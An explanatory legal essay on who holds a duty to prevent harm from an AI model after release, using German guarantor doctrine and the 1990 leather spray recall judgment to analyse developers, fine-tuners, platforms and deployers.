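# Who has a legal duty to prevent harm from an AI model after its release

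## Duties to act, and who is involved in releasing a model

In law, an omission is a failure to act. Someone who fails to prevent a harm, rather than causing it by something they do, is usually liable for it only if they had a legal duty to act. Such duties come with particular positions. A parent has one towards a child, a lifeguard towards swimmers and, in some circumstances, a manufacturer towards the people who use its products.

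An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. People go on using it for months or years after its release, often for purposes its makers never considered. If it starts giving people dangerous medical advice, the company that released it may be doing nothing when the harm occurs. It is unsettled whether anyone at the company then has a duty to step in. German criminal law has a detailed theory of when failing to act counts as causing harm, and its terms are useful outside Germany too.

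### Acts and omissions

*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) explains American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, with the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to avoid a collision, but a bystander who sees it coming has no duty to help, even if a shout would prevent it.

English law draws much the same line, and the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) shows how far it goes. Police officers attended an accident on black ice, cleared the debris, took down their "police slow" sign and left without doing anything about the ice. About twenty minutes later another car skidded on it, and two men died. The court assumed these facts were true and still dismissed a claim by one man's widow. Negligence law holds people liable for making matters worse,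 but generally not for failing to confer a benefit. The widow's lawyers argued that the police had made matters worse, because the first driver had been flagging down traffic until they arrived. The court accepted, for the first time, that a person who stops someone else's rescue effort can be liable for it, but it rejected the argument here because the officers had no reason to know that the driver was warning anyone.

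*The Negligence Liability of Public Authorities for Omissions* gives the two usual justifications for having no general duty to help others. The first is that forcing one person to help another invades the helper's freedom. The second, which the English judge Lord Hoffmann called the "why pick on me?" argument, is that where many people could have helped, there is no good reason to single out one of them. Neither justification works for a body that exists to give the help in question. The second also looks weak where one party understands the danger better than everyone else and can do more about it.

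Common-law countries generally do not make people help strangers, but most criminal codes in continental Europe contain an offence of failing to rescue (Verfassungsblog, 2023). However, Borysiak (2023), in *Tort liability for a failure to render assistance in a comparative perspective*, found no European system that writes the duty directly into its private law. Under § 323c of the German *Criminal Code* (1998), anyone who fails to help in an accident or emergency, when help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, faces up to a year in prison or a fine. This offence punishes the failure to help, but does not make a passer-by responsible for the death of the person they walked past. German law, like English and American law, holds someone responsible for such a death only if they had a special position.

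Abraham and Kendrick think the distinction between acts and omissions is confused. A driver who hits a pedestrian has also failed to brake. A landlord's duty to consider whether poor security exposes tenants to robbery is called an exceptional "affirmative" duty, yet like the driver's duty, it requires anticipating a risk and taking precautions. On their account, most of the exceptional duties are ordinary negligence duties. Software raises the same doubt, since a single event can be described as releasing a dangerous model or as failing to withdraw it. But the description matters when the danger was discovered only after release. No one may have been at fault at the time of release, in which case only the later failure to act could be a basis for liability.

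### Guarantors under § 13 of the German Criminal Code

Under Section 13, a person who fails to prevent a result that a criminal provision describes, such as a death or an injury, can be guilty of the offence as if they had caused that result. They must be legally responsible for ensuring that the result does not happen, and their inaction must be equivalent to committing the offence by a positive act. The court may reduce the sentence. A father who lets his baby starve is therefore guilty of a homicide offence, while a neighbour who knew and did nothing would ordinarily be liable only under § 323c.

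The section does not list who is "legally responsible". Fischer notes in *Die Garantenstellung aus Ingerenz* that this phrase is the only guidance the statute gives, and that lawyers have long considered the subject the "darkest chapter" in the general doctrine of criminal law. By contrast, Article 11 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) names the law, a contract, a risk-bearing community that people enter voluntarily, and the creation of a risk as grounds for a duty to act. In Germany the courts and scholars had to work out the grounds themselves. They call the special relation that gives rise to the duty a *Garantenstellung*, or guarantor position, and the person in it a guarantor.

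Heinrich (2025), a criminal law professor at Tübingen, divides guarantors into two types in a worksheet for students. Protective guarantors must protect a particular person or interest from any threat, as a mother must protect her child. Supervisory guarantors must keep a particular source of danger from harming anyone, as the owner of a vicious dog must. If the developer of an AI model (whoever trains it and first releases it) is a guarantor, it will normally be a supervisory one.

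Many of the protective positions come from statute or family ties. In Heinrich's account, parents, children and spouses must protect one another even if they are not close, but friends and drinking companions need not. A Michigan court decided in 1976 that drinking companions did owe each other a duty, but Abraham and Kendrick treat the case as an outlier. Police officers must prevent crimes within their area of responsibility.

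A person can also have a duty to act because they took on a task. *Übersicht Garantenstellung*, a German study sheet, gives doctors, mountain guides and babysitters as examples. The duty arises when they actually take on the task, even if the contract is invalid. Because others then rely on them, they cannot resign at the moment danger appears. English criminal law has a similar idea. In 1902, a court convicted a level-crossing keeper of manslaughter after he left the gate open and a train hit a cart, killing a man, even though the keeper's contract was with his employer and not with the victim.

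Anyone who creates or controls a source of danger holds a supervisory position and must make sure it does not injure others, even if creating it was lawful. Hefendehl's Freiburg lecture slides, *Das vorsätzliche Unterlassungsdelikt (Teil 2)*, give the examples of a tenant who has agreed to grit the path in winter and a driver to whom the owner has entrusted a car.

Scholars disagree most about whether prior dangerous conduct, in German *Ingerenz*, is a ground for a duty to act. Under this ground, someone whose earlier act created a danger must stop it from causing harm. A minority of scholars rejects it altogether. Hefendehl reports the legal scholar Bernd Schünemann's objection that such a person has given up control of events and now has no more power over them than any passer-by who could help. One answer is that the person sometimes keeps that power, as when a man lets his dog off the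 lead but could still call it back. Another is that it would be strange for the law to forbid people to create a danger and then allow them to do nothing about it.

Those who accept that earlier conduct can create a duty to act disagree about what kind of conduct does so. The prevailing view, which the Federal Court of Justice (Germany's highest criminal court) shares, is that the conduct must have breached a duty meant to protect the interest now at risk. Hefendehl gives the example of a burglar whose victim falls down the stairs while searching the house for him. The burglar is not a guarantor, because the ban on theft is not meant to prevent falls.

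In a harder case, a motorist driving within the speed limit struck a very drunk pedestrian. He stopped, ran back, saw nobody, and drove on although he suspected that he had badly injured someone. A lorry later ran over the unconscious man and killed him. The court held that the motorist was not a guarantor because nobody could prove that he had been at fault in the first collision. He would have fared worse under American tort law, where a duty can arise from a risk that a person created without negligence. Abraham and Kendrick give the example of a driver whose car stalls in the road through no fault of his own. He must still take care to protect oncoming traffic.

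The harm may also depend on a third person's choice after the initial conduct. In one case, an innkeeper kept serving a guest who he knew planned to drive home, and the guest killed somebody on the way. The Federal Court of Justice would treat the innkeeper as a guarantor only if the guest had visibly lost responsibility for his own actions, and being unfit to drive was not enough. This reasoning could help suppliers of general-purpose tools.

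Heinrich separately lists one more ground for a supervisory duty. A producer who has lawfully sold something that damages people's health even when used as intended must take preventive steps, such as a recall. That rule comes mainly from a criminal case about a leather spray.

### From a duty to a conviction

Even if someone is a guarantor, their liability depends on whether they breached the duty, whether the breach caused the harm, and whether the law imposes a penalty or a debt for it.

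Maastricht University's *German Amtsgericht on the duty to rescue*, a blog post that relies on press reports, describes the case of an 83-year-old man who fell in a bank in Essen and lay unconscious beside the cash machines. Cameras recorded four customers walking past, and a fifth called an ambulance after twenty minutes. The man died a week later. The four customers had a duty to help, and all but one, whom the court excused on medical grounds, had breached it. A medical report, however, found that the man would have died anyway. The court fined the other three between 2,400 and 3,600 euros, most likely under § 323c, which does not require proof that help would have saved anyone. Section 13 requires a link to an actual result, so the medical report would have been a serious obstacle to convicting anyone for the death, even a guarantor.

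A German case against two prison officers raised the question of whether they had breached their duty of care. They had allowed a prisoner with a long record of driving without a licence to leave an open prison unsupervised. While fleeing a police check, he drove against the traffic on a federal highway and killed another motorist. A regional court convicted both officers of negligent killing and gave them nine months on probation, but the Federal Court of Justice acquitted them in November 2019. Hartmann and Munzert explain in *The Criminal Liability of Corrections Officers in German Prisons* that criminal negligence requires a breach of the care that a thoughtful and responsible person would have taken, and a result that was reasonably foreseeable. The care taken must be judged from the position before the event. A wrong prediction amounts to a breach only if it rested on incomplete facts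 or on a plainly mistaken reading of them. By that standard, a developer who tested a model properly and wrongly judged it safe is not negligent merely because that judgment was wrong.

A breach of duty that causes harm may still go unpunished, because section 15 of the Criminal Code limits punishment to intentional conduct unless a provision expressly covers negligence. The Code punishes negligent killing with up to five years in prison, but it punishes ordinary fraud only when it is intentional.

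### People, companies and four kinds of liability

Most developers of large models are companies, and German criminal law does not apply to companies. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) studies image models that users misuse to produce child sexual abuse material. It gives the traditional reason for this exclusion, which is that a crime requires a conscious decision to break the law and a company has no consciousness. Other countries do convict companies, and Germany can impose administrative fines on them, but only a human can be charged with a crime in Germany. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues expect the defendant to be the company's legal representative, not the employees who wrote the code. Section 14 of the Criminal Code covers a slightly wider group. When a law depends on a special characteristic that the business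 has, Section 14 extends that law to the directors and to anyone the owner has commissioned to run part of the business or to perform its duties independently. This might include a head of safety with real authority.

Tort law applies readily to companies because its main purpose is to move a loss from the person who suffered it to whoever ought to bear it, and a company can owe money as well as a person can. In a negligence claim, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused the damage. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by its defective product even if it was careful. Regulatory duties, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, set out in advance what companies must do, and an authority can fine them for failing to do it, whether or not anyone was harmed. Criminal liability differs from all of these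 because it expresses blame and can lead to prison.

Sachoulidou (2024), in *AI Systems and Criminal Liability*, expects regulatory standards to help define due care in criminal negligence. A developer that met those standards could then argue that it acted lawfully, while one that ignored them would have a harder time in court.

### Developers, fine-tuners, platforms, deployers and users

Sachoulidou also describes what lawyers call the problem of many hands. So many people shape an AI system before and after it reaches the market that it can be hard to find the mistake that caused the harm, let alone the person who made it. For models, the chain usually starts with the developer. A fine-tuner trains the model further, which changes its behaviour. A hosting platform, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores and distributes other people's models. A deployer puts a model to use in a product,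 a service or an organisation, and a user types in requests. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

Much depends on how the developer released the model. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to it. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers set in training, anyone can download, run and change. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues make the same distinction in their scenarios. Once users download a model, they have access to it and can generate material without further involvement from the provider. With an app or a service, access begins only when the user sends a request, and every request passes through the provider's system.

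Suppose a company in Munich trains a language model and releases it in both forms. Its tests show that the model reliably declines to recommend doses of prescription drugs. A small firm downloads the weights and trains the model further on medical conversations so that it will answer patients more freely, which removes most of that caution. The firm uploads its version to a hosting platform, and a business that runs a health app builds that version into a chat service. A woman asks the app whether she can double her heart medication, follows the answer, and ends up in intensive care. Over the next month, three similar reports reach the Munich company, the platform and the app business.

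Nobody in this chain meant any harm, and the Munich company's last act was a release that looked careful at the time. The company could change its own hosted model that afternoon, but it cannot change the copy that the app is running. The app business could switch its service off within minutes. The platform could take the file down, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. The small firm knows best what it changed. The woman did as the app told her, which puts her in a different position from the innkeeper's guest. If she had asked for a dose that would kill her husband, her own crime would have come between the model and the death.

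## How selling a dangerous product creates a duty: the German leather spray judgment

In its *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) upheld the convictions of four managers whose leather sprays had made customers seriously ill, and it explained where a producer's duty to act comes from. Arslan's *Grundfragen der strafrechtlichen Produkthaftung* (2010) traces the debate over criminal product liability back to the trial of managers at the maker of Contergan, a sleeping pill containing thalidomide. The court in Aachen ended that trial without a verdict. Shortly before the leather spray case, a manager at a food wholesaler had failed to recall a spoiled delivery of almond cake, and several people fell ill. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his conviction for bodily injury without explaining where his duty came from.

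### From the first reports to the recall

The parent company made shoe and leather care products, including aerosol sprays for waterproofing, conditioning and dyeing. It sold them through two subsidiaries, each with its own brand. One supplied grocers, supermarkets and chemists, and the other supplied shoe and leather shops.

From late autumn 1980, customers reported falling ill after using the sprays. Most had trouble breathing, coughed, felt sick, shivered and ran a fever, and doctors regularly found fluid in their lungs. Many needed hospital treatment, and some were in such danger that they first went into intensive care. Most soon recovered fully, especially once doctors gave them cortisone.

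The company's staff examined returned cans and found no manufacturing faults. They noticed that one spray had contained more silicone oil since the middle of 1980 and reversed the change early in 1981, but people kept falling ill. Toxicologists from two chemical firms and a consulting doctor could not explain the illnesses. The company then removed the silicone oil altogether. It also discovered that it had changed its supplier of fluorocarbon resins in 1980, and in March 1981 it went back to the old one. By then the reports concerned both brands. In mid-April the company stopped making and selling some of the sprays, but it resumed a few days later after its own chemists had found nothing.

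On 12 May 1981 the parent company's four managing directors held a special meeting devoted solely to the injuries. They called in the head of the central laboratory, whom the judgment calls the chief chemist. He told them that the tests so far gave no sign that the sprays were toxic, and that there was no reason for a recall. He suggested hiring an outside institute to investigate further, putting warnings on every can and improving the existing warnings. The directors agreed, and decided to consider stopping sales, recalling the sprays or warning the public only if the investigations revealed a "real product defect" or a "demonstrable consumer risk". The heads of the two subsidiaries learned of the decision afterwards and adopted it for their own brands.

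Customers kept falling ill. The new investigations also failed to identify the harmful substance, and the company gradually improved its warnings. On 20 September 1983, more than two years after the meeting, it stopped sales and began a recall, but only after the Federal Health Office and the federal ministry responsible for health had intervened. Even then, it kept using some of the formulas.

The regional court in Mainz convicted two of the parent company's directors, the heads of both subsidiaries and the chief chemist. It gave the two directors suspended prison sentences of eighteen months each and one subsidiary head a suspended sentence of a year, and it also fined all three. The other subsidiary head and the chief chemist received only fines. Of the remaining two directors, one had died and the other faced separate proceedings. In July 1990 the Bundesgerichtshof confirmed the four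 managers' convictions, with small corrections, and acquitted the chief chemist.

### Ten injuries by act, thirty-two by omission

The Mainz court blamed the managers for 42 injuries. Four happened between 14 February 1981, when the company learned of a particular case, and the May meeting. The other 38 happened after the meeting.

In ten of those 38 cases, the customer had used a can that the company made or sold after 12 May. The Bundesgerichtshof treated these as harm by a positive act, because criminal law counts a company's ordinary production and sale of goods as the managing directors' own conduct, even if they never handled the goods themselves. In the other 28 cases, and in all four of the earlier ones, the can was already in the shops when the managers should have acted, but it had not yet reached the customer. Since the company had already sold these cans by then, the managers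 could be guilty only of leaving them in the shops.

Arslan explains that the original sale is usually not enough to convict producers. They mostly learn that a product is dangerous from reports of injuries, so at the time of sale they did not intend to hurt anyone and, if they tested the product properly, were not negligent. The prosecution can then rely only on what they failed to do after the sale.

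The offence was negligent bodily injury for the four early injuries and dangerous bodily injury for the 38 later ones. Dangerous bodily injury is an intentional offence, committed here through treatment that endangers life. The managers did not want anyone to fall ill, but under German law people also act with intent if they recognise that harm is possible and accept it. The court readily found such intent because the managers had held a meeting solely about the injuries. They may well have believed that they had no duty to recall the sprays, but the court regarded that as an avoidable mistake and upheld their convictions.

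The Bundesgerichtshof corrected the way the Mainz judges had counted the early offences. They had treated each of the four injuries as a separate crime because every new report reminded the managers of their duty. The Bundesgerichtshof counted them as one omission, since a single timely recall would have prevented all four injuries.

### Why the managers were guarantors

Liability for 32 of the 42 injuries therefore depended on whether the managers held a guarantor position. The Mainz court had based their duty directly on tort law, which requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their products after sale. The Bundesgerichtshof saw much merit in this approach, but it warned that tort rules exist to compensate people and that judges should not apply them in criminal law unexamined. It left the question open because it could derive the same duty from prior dangerous conduct.

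The court started from the prevailing version of this ground for a duty, which requires that someone broke a rule meant to protect the interest now at risk. It also looked for conduct that made the harm likely. For consumer goods, it asked whether the managers had put a product on the market that endangered the health of people who used it as intended, contrary to what those people could justifiably expect.

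The sprays met this description. None of the injured customers had misused them. The Mainz judges had also examined whether allergies or smoking might have been decisive. The Bundesgerichtshof considered this unnecessary, because allergy sufferers and smokers make up a considerable part of the population, and a product should normally be safe for them too unless the producer expressly warns them.

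It was harder to show that selling the sprays had been wrongful, since at first the company did not know they were dangerous. The court's main, very broad argument was that the law in principle forbids people to create dangers that will physically injure others unless somebody intervenes. The court derived this rule from the constitutional right to physical integrity and held that it applies even where no specific statute penalises the conduct. It then added a narrower argument from the Foodstuffs and Consumer Goods Act, which made it illegal to market everyday articles whose composition could make them harmful to health in their intended use. The company had done that when it delivered the sprays to the trade, and the ban existed to protect health.

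The court also rejected the defence of permitted risk, which covers risks that the law tolerates because the activity is useful and the required care was taken. A producer may escape criminal liability for the occasional defective item that even a well-run factory makes, but there were too many injuries here for that explanation.

The chemistry director objected that nobody could have called it careless to sell the sprays or leave them in the shops before the May meeting at the earliest. The court answered that the earlier conduct need not be careless. It is enough that the law disapproves of the danger that conduct produced, whether or not anyone is to blame for producing it. Hefendehl illustrates the distinction between wrong and blame with a man too drunk to be criminally responsible, who knocks somebody down and falls asleep beside him. The man wakes up sober and does nothing to help,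 and the victim dies. The man was not to blame for the blow, but it was still wrong, so he is a guarantor when he wakes.

The court did not think this made criminal liability too broad, because a guarantor commits an offence only by culpably failing to act. The managers became guarantors by putting the sprays on the market, but the courts punished them only for injuries that occurred after they had reason to act.

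### Why only a recall was enough

The sprays were mass-produced household products that endangered the health of an unknown number of people, so the managers had to take effective action. They had chosen better labels, but these would not change the cans already in shops. The court therefore did not have to decide whether the company could lawfully have kept selling the sprays with a stricter warning that described the danger correctly.

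The managers had also wanted to understand the cause before recalling the sprays. At their meeting they had made a recall depend on proof of a defect, although the injuries already showed a serious danger. The court held that the recall could not wait, even though no chemist had found the substance responsible. The Mainz judges had ruled out every other explanation for the injuries, and that was enough to blame the sprays.

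The chemistry director also argued that there was no duty to recall the sprays as long as the authorities, above all the Federal Health Office, considered other measures sufficient. The court disagreed. Those who make and sell a product must keep it from doing harm, whatever the authorities think necessary. A company that has the injury reports cannot leave the decision to an office that may know less.

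The cost of a recall did not excuse them either. A recall costs money and may damage a company's reputation, sales and profits, but the court gave priority to protecting customers from serious and sometimes life-threatening illness. It noted that leather sprays made up only about 6 to 8 per cent of the parent company's turnover, and that nothing suggested the 1983 recall had threatened the group's survival. The court thought the law might be different where customers face only minor harm and a recall could ruin the company. Cost is therefore relevant, but it must be far out of proportion to a risk to health to outweigh it.

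### What each manager had to do

The managing directors jointly had a duty to recall the sprays. The parent company's directors were responsible for all the sprays, and the head of each subsidiary only for its own brand. The parent company's four directors each ran a department (chemistry, technology and purchasing, administration, or sales). Normally a director is criminally responsible only for his own department, but in a crisis that affects the whole company, all of the management must act. This crisis affected every department, since chemistry had to consider the formula, purchasing the ingredients, administration the complaints, and sales whether to go on selling.

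The heads of the subsidiaries pointed out that they ranked below the parent company's sales director. It also seemed practically impossible to get a decision past the chemistry director. The court held that neither fact removed anyone's duty. At most, such pressures could affect whether a particular manager could reasonably be expected to act.

The Mainz court had gone further and thought that each manager could and should have arranged the recall on his own if the others refused. The Bundesgerichtshof corrected this, because the managing directors of a German limited company normally run it together and no single director could order a recall that concerned the whole company. At the parent company the directors decided by majority, but if they outvoted the chemistry director, the chairman of the supervisory board had the casting vote. Each manager therefore had to do everything possible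 and reasonable, using all his rights as a member of the management, to get a recall approved.

None of the managers had proposed a recall, so the court had no reason to say which steps a particular manager should have taken. It remains unclear how far a manager must go after losing a vote on a recall, for instance whether he must alert the authorities. The court did hold that a manager who never tried to bring about a recall cannot defend himself by saying that the others would have outvoted him. Otherwise every manager could escape liability by pointing to the inaction of the others.

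For the injuries after the meeting, the court reached this result by treating the managers as joint perpetrators, who are responsible for one another's contributions. They had a duty that they could only perform together, and they unanimously decided not to perform it. The heads of the subsidiaries joined them by approving the decision before the later injuries happened. *Wirtschaftsstrafrecht* (Kirsch 2010), a handout for law students, reprints part of the dispute that followed. The legal scholar Puppe called the reasoning circular. In her view, people are joint perpetrators only if they helped cause the harm, so a court cannot first call them joint perpetrators and then infer that they caused it. Beulke and Bachmann replied that a joint perpetrator must contribute something, but the contribution need not be a cause on its own. The requirements of a shared decision and an important role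 in the plan prevent the court's method from making uninvolved people liable.

That reply works for managers who attended the meeting or adopted its decision, but it does not cover the four earlier injuries, which happened before any joint decision. For those, the court argued that when a measure needs several people's cooperation, everyone who fails to contribute is a cause of the measure not being taken.

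### Control over goods that have left the company

Schünemann denied that producers have any duty under criminal law to recall goods they have sold. In his view, business owners are guarantors because they control dangerous things, and their duty lapses when the goods leave their control. Hefendehl explains that once a manufacturer has sold its goods to a wholesaler, it cannot legally make the wholesaler do anything with them. Schünemann concluded that the producer is then in the same position as an uninvolved third party. He also argued that basing the duty on past conduct has absurd results when people join or leave a company, but the court was not persuaded.

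The Bundesgerichtshof replied that a producer still has power over its goods after they leave the warehouse, above all over the route by which they are meant to reach the customer. For a duty to act, it matters only whether someone can in fact influence what happens, not whether they have a legal right to, and a recall is a familiar way of doing so. The court also distinguished the producer from an uninvolved third party. The company receives the reports of injuries, so it has the best overview. A recall by the producer is also more likely to work than a warning from anyone else, because dealers and customers expect the producer to know whether the product is defective, how great the danger is and what to do about it.

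For goods that can still be recalled, the court has the better argument. Schünemann was right that the company could not order a shop to return its cans, but it did not need to, because the Mainz court had found that a recall would have reached the dealers in time and that they would have followed it. The company did carry out a recall in 1983, so it is odd to say that its managers had no control over the cans in May 1981. Hefendehl reports that another leading scholar, Roxin, sees no real conflict between the two theories. Roxin argues that if the later course of a danger can still be controlled, it belongs to the sphere of the person responsible for it, so even a theory based on control can include a duty to recall.

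The court's reply is limited, though, because all 32 of the injuries by omission involved cans that were still on their way to the customer when the managers should have acted. The court did not have to decide what the company owed to people who already had a can at home, whom no message to dealers would have reached. Hefendehl notes that a manufacturer can still warn the public, but a warning works only if people hear it. The less influence a producer still has, the closer its situation is to the one Schünemann described.

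Knowledge and influence cannot fully explain the duty either. An independent toxicologist who discovered the danger first might also have warned the public effectively, but nobody would make her a guarantor for that reason. Unlike her, the company had put the cans into the shops and made money from them.

### Can a sale become wrongful in hindsight?

The court was less convincing on why the original sale was wrongful. Hefendehl objects that a legal duty can only influence what people do if they can recognise the risk when they act, so a danger that comes to light later cannot make the earlier sale a breach of duty. In his view, the court claimed to require wrongful conduct but in effect dropped the requirement. Arslan finds much the same criticism in Kuhlen and Brammsen. Brammsen adds that the right to physical integrity is not a general ban on causing injury, because the legislature must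 decide what is banned. Hassemer thought that judging the danger after the event was "explosive" for the people affected.

The example of the drunk man shows these critics' concern. He broke a rule that any sober person could have followed at that moment, whereas the managers, on the facts that the court assumed, may have broken no rule that a careful manager could have known about when the first cans left the factory. The judgment is also hard to reconcile with the earlier case of the motorist who hit a drunk pedestrian while driving within the speed limit. The law surely disapproves of that outcome, but the motorist was not a guarantor. The ban in the Foodstuffs and Consumer Goods Act would explain the difference, since it applied to harmful products as such and the motorist had broken no comparable rule. Brammsen rejects this explanation as well, because the managers had not broken the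 ban carelessly either. Even if he is wrong, the argument only helps with products that a similar ban covers.

The court could have avoided the problem by holding that any risky conduct, even if lawful, makes a person a guarantor. Some German scholars take this view, but most reject it for a reason Hefendehl explains. Suppose a woman lawfully wounds a man who is attacking her. If lawful conduct were enough, the attacker would have forced her into a special duty to save his life, and she could be guilty of homicide for walking away, while a passer-by who did nothing would face only the lesser offence of failing to help.

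Many of the critics therefore look for a reason that applies to producers in particular. Arslan found that they generally agreed with the court that the producers of the leather spray were guarantors, and disagreed only about why. Kuhlen relies on the producer's overview, expertise and ability to organise a response. Beulke and Bachmann argue that people who use their freedom to expose others to a special risk must avert the danger if they alone have the knowledge and means to do so, whether or not they did anything wrong. Hilgendorf considers it important that the producer profits from the source of danger and that only the producer can control it. Deutscher and Körner would adopt the tort duty to monitor products, as the Mainz court did.

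These explanations fit the facts better than the court's own. Several also build on the producer's overview and expertise, which the court cited in answering Schünemann and which the producer has whether or not the sale was wrongful. But they have a weaker legal basis. Hassemer warned that a vague test of increased risk would conflict with the constitutional rule that criminal offences must be clearly defined, and a test of who has the best overview could face the same objection.

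Hoyer proposes limiting the duty itself, so that a producer who did nothing wrong at the time of sale would have to spend up to its whole profit from the harmful product on recalling it, but no more. This would be fair to a careful company. But a product that sold badly and made people very ill would require hardly any recall, which does not fit the priority the court gave to health.

The judgment has kept its standing despite the criticism. *Necesidad y límites de la responsabilidad penal por el producto* (2002), a Spanish article, calls it fundamental and notes that the court returned to the subject in 1995. The 1995 case involved wood preservatives and mainly concerned proof of causation. In *Responsabilidad penal omisiva del fabricante o productor*, Juanatey Dorado considers four possible grounds for a duty where the product was correctly marketed: prior conduct, duties to contain risks,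 control of the product, and conduct that carries a heightened risk.

By 2016 the view that the sale need not be wrongful was well established in accounts of German law. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, writing about criminal liability for robots, call the leather spray judgment the leading case on criminal product liability. They say a producer must monitor what customers report, react to complaints at once and, if necessary, issue warnings, recall the product or stop selling it. A producer who fails to do so may be guilty of bodily injury or homicide by omission. In their account, the duty arises because the producer lawfully created a risk for the public in pursuit of its own economic interests.

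## Whether releasing an AI model creates the same duty

The leather spray managers were guarantors because they had marketed a product that endangered people who used it as intended, contrary to those people's justified expectations. A company that releases an AI model also gives people something they cannot examine for themselves. Whether its managers take on the same duty depends partly on how the harm comes about. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025) separates crimes that autonomous systems cause from crimes that people commit by deliberately using them. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine does harm in ordinary use. If a criminal has the same chatbot write software for an attack, he has chosen the harm himself and the chatbot has worked as designed.

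### Harm in ordinary use

Suppose a man asks the Munich company's own chat service whether he can take a common painkiller with his blood thinner. The model wrongly answers yes, so he takes it and suffers severe internal bleeding. The earlier conduct is easy to identify, because the company released the model.

It makes no difference that a model is software. Civil lawyers have long disagreed about whether product liability law covers software. Sabine Gless and Wolfgang Wohlers, writing mainly about automated cars in the *Schweizerische Zeitschrift für Strafrecht* in 2019, argue that criminal liability depends only on whether the maker took the care that the state of science and technology requires, not on the civil definition of a product. According to Schiemann's review (2025), Milan Schäfer likewise argues in *Artificial Intelligence und Strafrecht* (2024) that the rules on criminal product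 liability apply whenever someone puts an AI system on the market, whether or not it has a physical form.

The intended use of a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks, is harder to define than that of the sprays, which people bought to care for leather. If the company invites people to ask anything, medical questions are part of the intended use. Excluding them in its terms would hardly help the company if the model answers them readily and the company knows that people ask them.

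The manufacturer's duty in the leather spray case extended to allergy sufferers and smokers. By the same reasoning, an AI company's duty would extend to people who are ill, very young or in despair, since any popular chatbot has many such users. A company whose model encouraged self-harm could not defend itself by arguing that a stable adult would have ignored the encouragement.

The company will probably point out that a notice on the screen told the man that the model makes mistakes. German law generally does not hold one person responsible when another knowingly and freely endangers himself. According to Schiemann, Schäfer would apply this rule if the user performs the last human act before the harm and either knows the system's general risks or has received enough information about them from the maker. The man performed the last act when he swallowed the pills. If a notice about general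 risks were always enough, developers would escape liability in many cases, but Schäfer adds that this defence will usually fail if the maker neglected its own duties.

*Künstliche Intelligenz und Strafrecht* (Ibold, 2024) discusses a civil case about a galvanising spray that also suggests a general notice is not enough. The maker had printed the prescribed warning on its cans, but that warning covered only the dangers of the propellant gas. The Bundesgerichtshof did not let the maker rely on it when the danger came from the sprayed substance. By the same logic, a notice that a chatbot can be wrong would not cover its known tendency to approve dangerous combinations of medicines.

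The defence is even weaker when a model encourages self-harm, because it assumes the person can decide freely, and a teenager in a crisis often cannot.

The company also cannot argue that the model made its own decision. Schäfer denies that an AI system can be a responsible third party whose intervention relieves the maker of responsibility. This matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If an agent is given a harmless task but carries it out in a way that injures someone, no free human decision comes between the release and the injury.

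The company might also say that nobody could have foreseen this particular answer. Gless and Wohlers speak of "foreseeable unforeseeability", meaning that makers of such products know they cannot predict everything the products will do. They reject the conclusion that makers, unable to foresee the accident, are never negligent, because that would leave users and even uninvolved passers-by to bear the risks of innovation. They also reject the conclusion that makers, having had to expect anything, are always negligent, because that would bring liability without fault into criminal law and might keep life-saving products off the market.

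Ibold explains that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) requires only that a person could foresee the final result, unless events took a course outside all ordinary experience. A developer can usually foresee that wrong medical advice will injure somebody, so a lack of foreseeability will rarely protect it. The outcome depends more on whether the developer was allowed to take the risk.

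### When a release is wrongful

Ibold traces the idea of permitted risk to the legal scholar Carl Ludwig von Bar, who observed in 1871 that certain businesses, such as gasworks and railways, would in all probability kill a number of people over the years, including some who had never chosen to be involved. These businesses also met a regular need. A developer whose chatbot has millions of users is in a similar position. It can be almost certain that one of the chatbot's answers will hurt someone, but this does not by itself make the release wrongful.

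According to Ibold, a court would first look for written rules about the risk and, if none settled the matter, would weigh the benefits against the dangers. Breaking a written rule counts against a company only if the rule protects life and health and covers the danger that led to the harm. For example, the Bundesgerichtshof has held that the ban on overtaking at junctions protects traffic joining the road, not the driver being overtaken. A company also stays within the permitted risk if it departs from a rule but achieves the same safety in another way.

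Working from the draft of the EU's AI Act, Ibold finds that most of its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, risk management and human oversight, protect life and health. The duties to document and log what a system does mainly help to establish afterwards who was responsible, so in her view missing documents or logs would not by themselves make a release wrongful in criminal law. She also does not treat the draft's silence about lower-risk systems as permission, because the drafters expected general product safety law to cover these systems where they form part of products. Judges could therefore still require, for instance, sound training data.

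When Gless and Wohlers wrote, many of the necessary standards did not exist, such as how much training data is enough, what error rate is low enough and how well a system must resist hackers. Until such standards exist, Gless and Wohlers rely on two general principles. Anyone who creates a risk must take all reasonable precautions against it, and nobody may take on a task that they should realise is beyond them. Gless and Wohlers warn that judges who apply these principles after an accident may find almost any risk unacceptable, so they insist that courts judge the risk as it appeared before the accident.

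Compliance with Schäfer's test is easier to measure. In Schiemann's summary, a maker is not negligent if extensive and suitable tests show that the system makes fewer errors than a human, or in exceptional cases the same number. The system must also perform at least as well as any technical alternative that outperforms humans, and the maker must have taken every reasonable step to reduce the risk. Meeting these conditions is not enough if a qualified person could reasonably check each decision and would make the system safer by doing so.

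The test suits a system that does one job, such as reading X-rays. With a general-purpose model, it is unclear whose errors should serve as the comparison. A chatbot may make more mistakes about medicines than a pharmacist, but fewer than the friend the user would otherwise have asked. Ibold argues that test statistics are also less informative about general-purpose models, also called foundation models, because people can use them in so many ways. She concludes that their makers must test more before release, and monitor and update more afterwards. She compares these models to medicines, whose effects are also only partly predictable, and which must go through clinical trials and continued monitoring. She thinks a company may not be allowed to release an AI product yet if the product could do serious harm and the company knows far less about it than about a conventional one.

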